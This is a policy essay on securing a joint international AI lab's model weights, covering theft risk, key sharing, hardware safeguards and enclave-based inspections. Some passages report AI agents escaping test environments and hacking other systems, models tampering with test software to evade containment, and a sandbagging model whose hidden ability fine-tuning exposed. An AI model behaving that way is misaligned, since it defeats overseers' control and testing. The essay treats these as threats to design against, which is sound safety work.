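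Gekker and colleagues rank insiders among the most significant risks of weight theft, and warn that one compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They also describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States.

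Company background checks usually cover criminal records and past employment, but they are poor at detecting contacts with a foreign intelligence service or debts that make someone easy to bribe. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to help labs vet staff more as defence contractors do, by checking finances, foreign contacts and travel, and repeating the checks over time. The experts they consulted ranked this tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in the ten most important measures. The agenda also warns that excessive restrictions can slow research and drive away talented people.

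More copies mean more insiders. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, although others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If each holder needed thirty such people, nine holders would need 270. Nine governments would probably vet them by nine different standards, and checks on foreign contacts are awkward in an organisation whose purpose is to bring foreigners together. (Staff may also spy for the member states that sent them, a risk that needs separate treatment.)

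### Keeping track of how the model is used

Extra copies also make the model's use harder to track, even if nobody steals one. A member that wants to know every use of the model must know every place where it runs. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult, because all use would have to be both known and monitored. They describe the closely watched data centre mentioned earlier as "one promising approach".

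For now, keeping the weights at a few sites looks like the only practical way for members to account for most use of the model. In principle, inspectors could instead monitor chips wherever they are, and Scher and Thiergart discuss devices attached to chips that could report on their work. But these devices still need to be developed and made hard to tamper with. The monitoring would also have to cover very small installations, because a trillion-weight model can run on about 32 chips, far fewer than the 5,000 that Scher and Thiergart treat as a small-to-medium amount when they discuss covert training.

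Each licensed copy would need its own monitors, and its holder would have to let the other members see how its ministries used the model. A member that wanted a copy so that it could keep its questions private would presumably refuse. The members would then have to choose between that holder's privacy and a full account of the model's use.

### Leaks that do not need a copy

Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model. Unlike taking the weights file, it is done through the model's public interface and needs no break-in, but the thief has to pay for a training run.

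Public accusations of theft do not always distinguish between copying a model's weights and asking the model millions of questions. In July 2026 the White House accused China of "large scale" theft from American companies in building its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the accusation concerned Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, and that Anthropic was the alleged victim. Moving the weights to a safer data centre would help against copying but not against mass questioning, which the developer has to address by controlling accounts.

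Distillation can also be legitimate. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading closed labs sell American developers the right to train on their models' outputs. A joint lab could offer its members the same right, which might satisfy some that would otherwise ask for a copy.

Test results for Kimi K3 hint at what distillation may fail to transfer. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

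The Decoder's headline suggested that distillation might explain the gap. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss, and American companies train their models to refuse much of this work. But the score does not show that Moonshot distilled anything, since a model trained from scratch could have the same weakness. Someone who stole the weights could simply train the model to stop refusing.

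The number of copies affects distillation less than it affects theft. A single custodian that serves millions of people is already exposed to distillation. Nine holders would make distillation somewhat easier, because someone could spread questions among them and stay below each holder's question limit, unless the holders pooled their logs. A holder could also distil its own copy without any outsider seeing the questions.

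The lab's methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, unlike the weights, which can be locked away as a single file. Someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. Limiting copies does little to prevent this, though holders that adapt the model themselves will need more people who understand how the lab built it.

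### How long a stolen copy matters

The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

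The two ends of the estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the estimate does not cover other abilities or predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

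Later measurements fall in roughly the same range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end. On general ability, the research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the cyber gap had "broadly held". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated attacks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June. Moonshot seems to have caught up a good deal within months of Kimi K3's poor score in July, whatever caused that score.

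These figures give the age of the closed model that today's open models can match, but the members of a joint lab need to know how long open models will take to match the one they have just trained. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* raises this difficulty with the 4.3-month gap between OpenAI's o1-preview and the open model DeepSeek R1. It is unclear whether to assign that gap to the date of the earlier model or the later one. When progress is uneven, the next gap could be much longer than the last. Hedlin says some safety experts expect governments to stop developers from publishing open-weight models, which would also lengthen the gap.

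If the gap stays at four to seven months, a thief who takes a frontier model on the day its training ends gains about that much time over everyone who waits for a free equivalent, which may be long enough to do serious damage. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and a theft would take that time away. A thief who takes the same model half a year later, or who has to draw the weights out over 230 days, gains much less, because open models may have caught up by the time the theft is complete. If the joint lab's model is half a year behind the leading American models, stealing it may bring almost no new ability, though the thief could still learn about the lab's methods or any confidential training data.

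Drafters should therefore set t in the formula to the period in which a theft would do harm. If a stolen model matters only for its first six months, nine holders, each with a 2 percent annual risk of theft, face about a 9 percent chance of a harmful theft of that model, and one holder faces about 1 percent. But if the lab keeps training new models and sends each one to all nine holders at once, there is always a recent model to steal. The risk over three years is then back at 42 percent, unless the agreement delays sending the copies.

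## Choosing who holds the weights

Keeping a single copy lowers the risk of theft, but it makes every member depend on whoever controls that copy. A fire or an attack might destroy it. The host might seize the model for its own purposes, or keep it running but shut the other members out, much as the US order of 12 June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign users.

A host government may be able to seize a model through legal powers alone. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, and the president control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities needed for those contracts. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, these powers might achieve much the same result as nationalising the AI companies, although their feasibility is disputed, especially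 without approval from Congress or the courts. If a joint lab in the United States hired an American company to train its model, the other members could find the US government directing their contractor.

Destruction is easier to protect against, because the lab can store encrypted backups abroad. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for model weights. Someone who has the whole file but not the keys should be unable to recover anything useful. Such a backup does not count as a second copy, since whoever stores it cannot run it. But *CryptoTensors* assumes that a trustworthy service holds the keys, and does not cover how to protect that service. The main difficulty for a joint lab is deciding who runs it.

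### One site, shared keys or several vaults

In the simplest arrangement, one host controls everything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests something close to this, in which a US-led partnership with allies could concentrate frontier training at heavily secured facilities. The members could instead keep one site but split the decryption key among themselves, so that the host cannot unlock the weights alone. Or they could build two or more equally well-guarded vaults in different states.

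| Arrangement | Seizure by a host | Loss of a site | Cut-off of other members | Exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one host | Easy | Fatal without backups | Easy | One target |
| One site, shared keys | Harder, if the hardware can hide the weights from the host | Survivable with encrypted backups and enough key holders | Easy at that site, but the others could unlock a backup elsewhere | One target, plus backups that are useless without the key |
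| Two or more vaults | Easy for each host at its own vault | Survivable | Hard, unless the hosts act together | Several targets |

Vaults in several countries protect members best against a cut-off, because a copy of the model in another country keeps running whatever the first host does. They do not stop a host from misusing the copy in its own vault, and each vault adds to the risk of theft, as estimated earlier. The hosts must also be unlikely to side with each other, since two closely allied states might shut out the same member at the same time.

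Shared keys seem to avoid this trade-off by letting the members keep one running site while taking away the host's power to act alone. Whether they do depends on how the key works and on what happens after the members use it.

### How several members can share one key

Threshold key sharing splits a key so that a set number of holders can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing.

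Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1 the line gives 10. At x = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at x = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The three holders receive 10, 2 and 5 as their shares.

Any two holders can redraw the line, because two points determine it. The holders of 10 and 2 see that the line changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step. Modulo 11, −8 is the same as 3, so the slope is 3. They subtract 3 from 10 to go back one step and get the secret, 7. The holders of 10 and 5 find a change of −5, or 6, over two steps, so the slope is again 3. The holders of 2 and 5 find a change of 3 in one step, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7.

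One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The share 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, but it fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10 or a secret of 1 with a slope of 9 equally well. Every number from 0 to 10 remains as likely as before. More computing power does not help, because the share does not contain the missing information.

To require six holders instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve whose formula goes up to x⁵. Six points determine this curve, but with only five, every secret is still possible. Real keys use a vastly larger number than 11, but the arithmetic is the same. The lab would normally split the key rather than the weights, because each share is as large as the secret. Splitting two terabytes of weights would give every holder two terabytes to store, whereas a share of the key takes only a few dozen bytes.

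In this basic version, someone must create the key before splitting it, and someone must reassemble it to use it. Either of them could keep a copy. Newer methods avoid both steps. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites build a joint public key, and each keeps its own part of the secret key. To decrypt a result, every site contributes a partial decryption and the system combines them, so the complete secret key never exists anywhere. On a small medical survival model, the method produced coefficients that matched the unencrypted calculation to within about two trillionths. But all three sites must take part, so any one of them can block decryption.

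### Forethought's custody clause

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains the most specific published plan for sharing control of a joint lab's weights. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a shared satellite network. The plan is concrete enough to test, though he calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

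The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same text, suggests Shamir's method in a footnote. MacAskill says the arrangement is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

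Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption. The United States would count as one of the nine, with no veto. The five English-speaking founders would need at least one of the other four to reach six. Those four, which MacAskill includes for their role in making chips, could block decryption by themselves. If the United States left, the remaining eight could still gather six shares, but if Britain, Canada and Australia left with it, the other five could not decrypt a model they had helped pay for.

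By contrast, the plan allocates votes on releasing the weights by ownership. The United States would have 52 percent, the eight other founders 15 percent between them, and other countries and investors the rest. A release needs two-thirds of the votes. Everyone else together has only 48 percent, so the United States can veto any release. If it really has 52 percent, it also can't approve a release alone. With all the other founders it would reach 67 percent, which is barely enough.

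The balance of votes could shift further towards the United States. Forethought lets companies buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent open to new investors, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a release, so the United States still could not approve one alone. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill probably did not intend this result, since he presents the rule as a real constraint on American power. Drafters who borrow the plan should settle which shares count and put the founders' condition in the treaty.

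They would also have to decide what happens when key holders won't follow a vote. Six founders without the United States would hold less than 15 percent of the votes but enough shares of the key to decrypt the weights. If they also had the encrypted file, they could release the weights in breach of the treaty, and the American veto would be only a legal objection. Conversely, if the project voted for a release, four founders could block it by refusing to supply their shares. In practice the key holders would decide, because decryption depends on their shares and not on the vote.

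#### Kill switches and divided data centres

Forethought adds two physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Dividing the computing matters because the founders can't use a key without machines to run the model on. If the United States closed its half, the other founders could still supply six shares of the key and run the model on their half. But dividing the computing also means running the model in several countries, so the plan combines shared keys with several vaults, and having several vaults increases the exposure to theft.

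A kill switch can stop a host from using the seized data centre, but it can't retrieve weights that the host has already moved to other machines. Giving each of the nine founders a switch that works alone would also be dangerous, because a hacker or a reckless government would need only one to shut the project down. Requiring several founders to act together would make the switches safer but slower, and a host planning a seizure could cut the connection first.

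MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version offers an alternative in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This seems easier to accept, because no state could destroy another's property. It is also weaker, because a founder whose chips were in the United States would have to destroy them inside a building that the United States controlled, and a founder whose chips were at home could not destroy the American half.

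The draft treaty keeps only the even division of computing, and omits both the key sharing and the kill switches. The proposal's summary presents the encryption as settled, but the detailed version begins with the words "If technically feasible".

### Capturing the weights while they are in use

Shared keys protect stored weights well, but that protection ends when the model runs, because an ordinary chip needs the weights in readable form to multiply them. If the six founders followed the procedure and unlocked the model for a legitimate purpose, they would still be putting readable weights inside the host's building, and the host would not need a key to get them.

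Members could try to limit this by approving each use separately, but a popular model answers questions continuously, and six governments could not convene for each one. They would more likely approve starting the model, then leave it decrypted in memory for days or weeks. The problem is worse during training, because the machines work on readable weights for months before there is a finished model to lock away. A host could copy the weights before the members received their first shares. Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts to protect data in use focus mainly on running models, and that training needs equivalent protection.

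The main protection available today is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that keeps its contents from the rest of the machine. Cloud companies and chip makers sell these, and members could send their shares of the key only to an enclave that had proved it was running approved software. That would stop a curious administrator, and probably many thieves. But Gekker and colleagues warn that enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even the most advanced ones depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of these can expose the weights. A host state could mount such an attack because it has capable attackers, unlimited time and physical control of the machine.

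The agenda proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside one sealed enclosure. It would have no operating system and would accept only the few instructions needed to run a model. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, with no path out. If it worked, the members could place their model in a host's building without trusting the host. The agenda gives estimates of 18 months to four years for enclosures that resist state attackers, and says the complete module is probably several years from production.

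The module still leaves open who controls the keys. In today's enclaves, the hardware manufacturer controls them by default, as Gekker and colleagues point out. Nine governments could therefore divide a key carefully and still depend on a chip company, very likely an American one, to protect its own keys from its government.

Computing on weights that stay encrypted would remove the problem in principle. The lymphoma calculation described above works this way, and the sites decrypt only the results. But these methods are still enormously slower than ordinary computing, and nothing suggests that they could run a frontier model soon.

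### When the key holders disagree

Disagreements between members could also make the weights inaccessible. A government might withhold its share of the key over an unrelated trade dispute, or an election might bring in a minister who wants the project to fail. If four of the nine founders lost their shares through carelessness or an attack, the stored weights would be permanently lost, and key sharing would have caused the loss that backups were meant to prevent.

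Raising the threshold makes it harder for a small group of members to decrypt the weights, but easier for a small group to block decryption. With nine holders, the number needed to decrypt and the number needed to block always add up to ten. If decryption takes five holders, five can block it. If it takes seven, three can block it, and if all nine must agree, a single member can stop the project. Among EFAI's seven governments, a two-thirds rule would require five to decrypt and allow three to block.

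The agreement has to specify what happens when members cannot agree. If the model stops by default, any small group of members can use the threat of a shutdown as leverage. If it keeps running, the host has little reason to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a way to soften this choice for AI chips in general. Work the authorities had already approved, such as running a model they had found safe, could stay allowed permanently. A joint lab could apply the same rule to ordinary government services and require six new approvals only for new versions, further training or a release. This would protect members from a sudden shutdown, but they could not stop an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous.

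### Chips that obey several governments

Aarne and Petrie's report belongs to a 2025 series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG would add a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor the chip and stop it if necessary. The series overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledges that several technical problems must be solved before a flexHEG would be effective and secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies that the device's rules should change only when enough of the parties named on a list authorise it. These are designs, and no chip controlled jointly by several governments seems to be in use yet.

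For a joint lab, the most useful part is the operating licence, a signed permission without which the chip will not run. It could expire after a week, so that members would have to keep renewing their consent. The members could require signatures from six of the nine states, which would make it hard for the host to use the model alone but easy for four members to stop the chips by refusing to sign. Or they could accept a signature from any one member. Aarne and Petrie describe this second design, in which the states can disable somebody's chips only if they all refuse to sign. It protects a member against a cut-off far better than the six-signature rule does, but it would let a host that had seized the building sign its own licence.

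If several governments control a chip, they must also ensure that none of them has secretly weakened it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a security processor. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They also suggest nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They think the extra expense would be bearable if it raised the cost from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. International staff would watch production, and inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices.

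Sampling is better at detecting large-scale cheating than the theft of a model. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device in a batch that contains 1,000 of them. But they also say that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device, and the chance of catching that one is 0.1 percent. So this kind of inspection could give members some confidence that the host is not running a large secret project, but almost none that it has not taken the weights.

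Giving every state a say over updates is also dangerous because a state that secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign the update that would close the gap. It would then be the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such agreements unacceptable to key states. In a joint lab, the host is best placed to find such a flaw because it has the chips, so it probably should not have a veto over security fixes, even if it keeps one over everything else.

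### A model that nobody holds whole

Another approach is to split the weights so that no one place holds the complete set. A large model consists of many layers, each passing its result to the next, so different participants can hold different layers and send the intermediate results onward. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this developed at the company Pluralis Research.

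If the pieces never changed, a participant could collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name, receiving a different piece each time. The Pluralis method therefore keeps changing the pieces so that old and new ones do not work together. Suppose one participant's piece multiplies a number by 6 and the next participant's multiplies the result by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. If the first is doubled and the second halved, they multiply by 12 and 2.5, which still makes 30. But a thief who kept the old 6 and later obtained the new 2.5 would get 15 instead of 30. The real method changes the pieces using large random matrices, which it then discards.

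Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models, with half a billion and one billion weights, with little effect on their performance. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the response time and 10 percent to the memory needed. To simulate a theft, the researchers also combined mismatched pieces and retrained the result, which took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. A thief could therefore still save up to 40 percent of that computing.

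The experiments ran on a single machine that simulated the participants, and the method assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small share of the computing power. Those assumptions fit thousands of internet volunteers much better than a joint lab. In MacAskill's plan the United States would have half the computing power, and if the model's pieces ran in duplicate across the project, a host with half the machines could easily hold every piece at once. The changing transforms would not stop it from assembling the model, because pieces from the same moment fit together.

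Drafters could instead give each member different layers and forbid duplicates. The host would then never have the whole model, but any member could stop the model by switching off its own layers. Every word of every answer would also travel through all the members' countries. Long and colleagues cite a system that runs a model of 70 billion weights across the internet at up to six tokens, or word fragments, a second. That speed may be enough for an emergency service, but not for a busy ministry.

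The method also conflicts with the inspections that members want. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling them. Fine-tuning exposed a hidden ability in the sandbagging game described earlier, but an inspector who never had the whole model could fine-tune it only if every participant cooperated. Members would have more assurance about who holds the model, but they would lose some of their ability to examine it.

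### Two freezers for smallpox

States have faced a similar choice with variola, the smallpox virus. In 1977, the year of the last natural case, several laboratories still held stocks. By the end of 1983, all known stocks were in two places, one American and one Soviet, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). The stocks are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk. Both work under the authority of the World Health Organization (WHO).

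The smallpox virus is kept in two equally guarded vaults, one held by each of the two Cold War superpowers, and neither can cut the other off. Other countries have no stocks of the virus and can't open the vaults. They get only inspections and a vote in the World Health Assembly. A 2007 assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish the reports after removing sensitive details. Independent experts usually visit when a laboratory has shut down for maintenance, so that they can enter rooms that would otherwise be hard to reach.

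The inspections have continued despite very bad relations between the two hosts. Experts visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026, where WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction. The visits have not always taken place every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that included the pandemic. Such a gap would matter far more for an AI model, which could be obsolete before the inspectors returned.

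Inspection did not lead to shared control either. In its report on the 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2017) accepts no responsibility for the site, leaves safe storage to the CDC, and asks the CDC for an action plan within 30 days. Other states have had little success in getting the stocks destroyed. WHO's expert committee voted unanimously in 1994 to recommend destroying them, but the World Health Assembly put this off until 1999, according to the Institute of Medicine. Both vaults were still open for inspection in 2025 and 2026. Once a state has a vault, the other members should not expect to persuade it to close the vault.

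Recommendations from 1994 bar laboratories outside the two repositories from holding more than 20 percent of the variola genome at any one time. A later review, *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, gives the same limit. Researchers can therefore do useful work without having enough of the genome to make the virus. A joint lab could likewise lend a member state some of a model's layers for study.

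But a limit on what someone holds "at any one time" makes little sense for data. A laboratory that borrowed a different fifth of the weights on each of five occasions, and secretly kept copies, would have the whole model. The joint lab would have to either lend each member the same part every time and prevent members from pooling their parts, or change the parts between loans, as Long and colleagues do.

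The comparison also fails because the virus can stay frozen most of the time. A few researchers handle it occasionally in sealed laboratories, while a model is worth its cost only if many people use it every day. Two vaults of frozen virus are a modest risk compared with two data centres connected to the ministries of nine countries. The closest a joint lab could come to the two-vault arrangement would be to run the model at one site and keep an encrypted backup, with some idle chips, in another member's territory. Six founders could then open the backup if the main site's host cut them off. Members would get much of the insurance of a second vault with less exposure to theft, but they would have to pay for chips that are rarely used.

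Even for smallpox, securing the known stocks may not have been enough. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that in 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten ampoules of live virus that had been in storage for more than 60 years. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* cites an American intelligence review that concluded four countries held undeclared stocks, and a Soviet defector's account of tons of weaponised virus. If that account is right, one of the two states trusted with a repository had run a huge secret programme. Inspectors at the official repository could not have found it, and a hidden copy of a model would be even harder to find.

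Scientists can now also make the smallpox virus without any stock. Its genetic sequence is public, and *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (WHO, 2015) reported that a skilled laboratory technician could recreate it. Researchers later built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, and two of them wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) that such methods compromise the whole approach of securing an agent by locking up its stocks. A closed model's weights are harder to recreate, because the lab doesn't publish them and a rival that knows how the lab trained the model must still pay to train its own. But that advantage lasts only until open models catch up, which has recently taken months, while keeping the virus in two freezers has remained useful for more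 than forty years.

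## Inspecting a model without letting it leave

A member without a copy can still examine the model if its inspectors run their tests where the weights are kept. The lab will want to stop inspectors from leaving with the weights or its training methods, while the inspectors will want to keep their test questions from the lab. The procedure described here starts by establishing which model is under inspection and ends, months later, with checks that members are still using that model.

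### Fixing which model the inspectors see

Before the inspectors choose their tests, the lab gives every member a fingerprint of the weights. The lab computes it with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, usually 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same number, but changing even one of a trillion weights gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the weights from the number, or to build a second file with the same number.

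The fingerprint guards against a swap. If a host showed inspectors a harmless model and ran another, the two fingerprints would not match. But the lab could fingerprint a decoy from the start, present it at every inspection and never use it for anything else. Only checks on the service that members use can detect this.

Legitimate changes to a model also alter its fingerprint. Labs often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory, and the rounded file has a new fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rounding the weights inside a secure enclave, the protected part of a chip described earlier. The enclave then signs a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. The lab should also fingerprint the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because they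 affect its answers.

### Bringing tests that the lab has not seen

If the lab knows the inspectors' questions, it can train the model to answer them. This can also happen by accident, when test questions end up in the text that labs train on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A promise not to log the questions helps, but the inspectors have to trust the lab to keep it.

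If the inspectors' questions leaked, the model would do much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Inspectors could check for this by saving half of their questions for the next inspection. They also need to keep the questions secret because those about biological or nuclear weapons can reveal what a government knows. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks of testing models together with a rival.

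Inspectors also have to write test programs for a model they have never used. In Trask and colleagues' method, the lab can supply a mock model that accepts the same inputs but contains nothing secret, so inspectors can get their programs working before running them on the real model.

Both sides' code may be confidential, because the lab's code reveals how the model is built and the inspectors' code reveals what they are looking for. Yet neither side can safely run code it has not read, since that code might send secrets out. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The other side then learns that the hidden code cannot send anything out, without learning what it computes.

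### Containing the model as well as the data

The tests run in the lab's building on machines disconnected from other networks. This keeps the inspectors from taking the weights and the lab from learning the test questions. If this isolation failed, the members might detect network traffic where there should be none, or find a secret question in the lab's logs.

The room also has to contain the model. To test dangerous abilities, inspectors may let it run commands and attack practice targets with its safeguards switched off. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists agents that compromise security measures among the threats to AI facilities. The AI Security Institute published an update on 1 October describing the security changes it had made to its own evaluations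 and the work that remained. At a joint lab, an escaped model might be very close to the systems that serve every member.

Inspectors should copy any website or software that a test needs into the room beforehand, because a live internet connection gives the model a way out. They should also treat commands aimed at the test equipment, rather than the practice target, as a reason to stop. Enclaves make this monitoring harder because they hide the model's activity from guards as well as thieves. The monitoring program would have to run inside the enclave, and both sides would have to approve its code.

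Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help contain a model. If the model tampered with its test software, the software's fingerprint would change and the machine would halt. This would work only if the machine kept taking new fingerprints while the software ran. Their system takes them as the software loads, so a model that later exploited a flaw in the running program might go undetected.

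### Tying the result to the fingerprint

Inspectors who watch a screen in the host's building cannot tell what the machine behind it is running. Attestation is meant to give them evidence of this. A chip that supports it leaves the factory containing a secret number, which it uses to derive a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before passing control to it. The chip then signs a report listing the fingerprints. Inspectors compare the list with the fingerprints they expect. They also require the signed report to include a random number they have just sent, so that the host cannot reuse an old report.

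The inspectors also need to know which software those expected fingerprints belong to. One solution is to publish the source code in a form that always compiles into exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the file, and one honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

To connect the test result with the model, the enclave signs a single statement containing the result and the fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the questions. If the host ran the tests on another model, the statement would contain the wrong fingerprint. The host might also claim that a technical fault stopped the enclave from producing a statement, so the agreement should count a missing statement as a failed inspection.

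Engineers have tried parts of this procedure on increasingly realistic models. The non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot in 2024 with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using public material in place of real secrets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report testing GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call.

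Schnabl and colleagues then used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their Amazon enclaves could use only ordinary processors, so the model produced fewer than two tokens a second. The same model, uncompressed, produced 202 a second on an AI chip without an enclave. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the AI chip. (The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches the run on ordinary processors without an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

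In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 percent for the extra computing.

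This is impressive, but a suspicious member state would probably want more. An enclave protects its users as long as the company running the machines and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the AVERI test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the attestation. AVERI also had to accept some code it could neither inspect nor check against the agreed list, because rewriting it would have taken too much work. A joint lab's host would be in Google's position, and might also be able to put legal pressure on a chip maker in its own territory.

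The pilots also fell short of what a joint lab would need. Inspectors could only query the models, while checking some of the claims listed earlier requires white-box access. In principle, inspectors could submit a fine-tuning program to an enclave in the same way as a test. The Google pilot also used a single chip, while a frontier model needs many. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a larger cluster could leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues describe tests on many machines as the next milestone. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

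#### Where enclaves fail

Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways, including inferring secrets from side effects such as timing and disturbing the hardware so that it makes revealing errors. Physical access makes attacks easier. In 2025, academic researchers showed that inexpensive equipment fitted between a server's processor and its memory could extract the keys that sign attestations. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's own paper on the H100, the chip used in the Google pilot, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it offers. A host is best placed to make such attacks.

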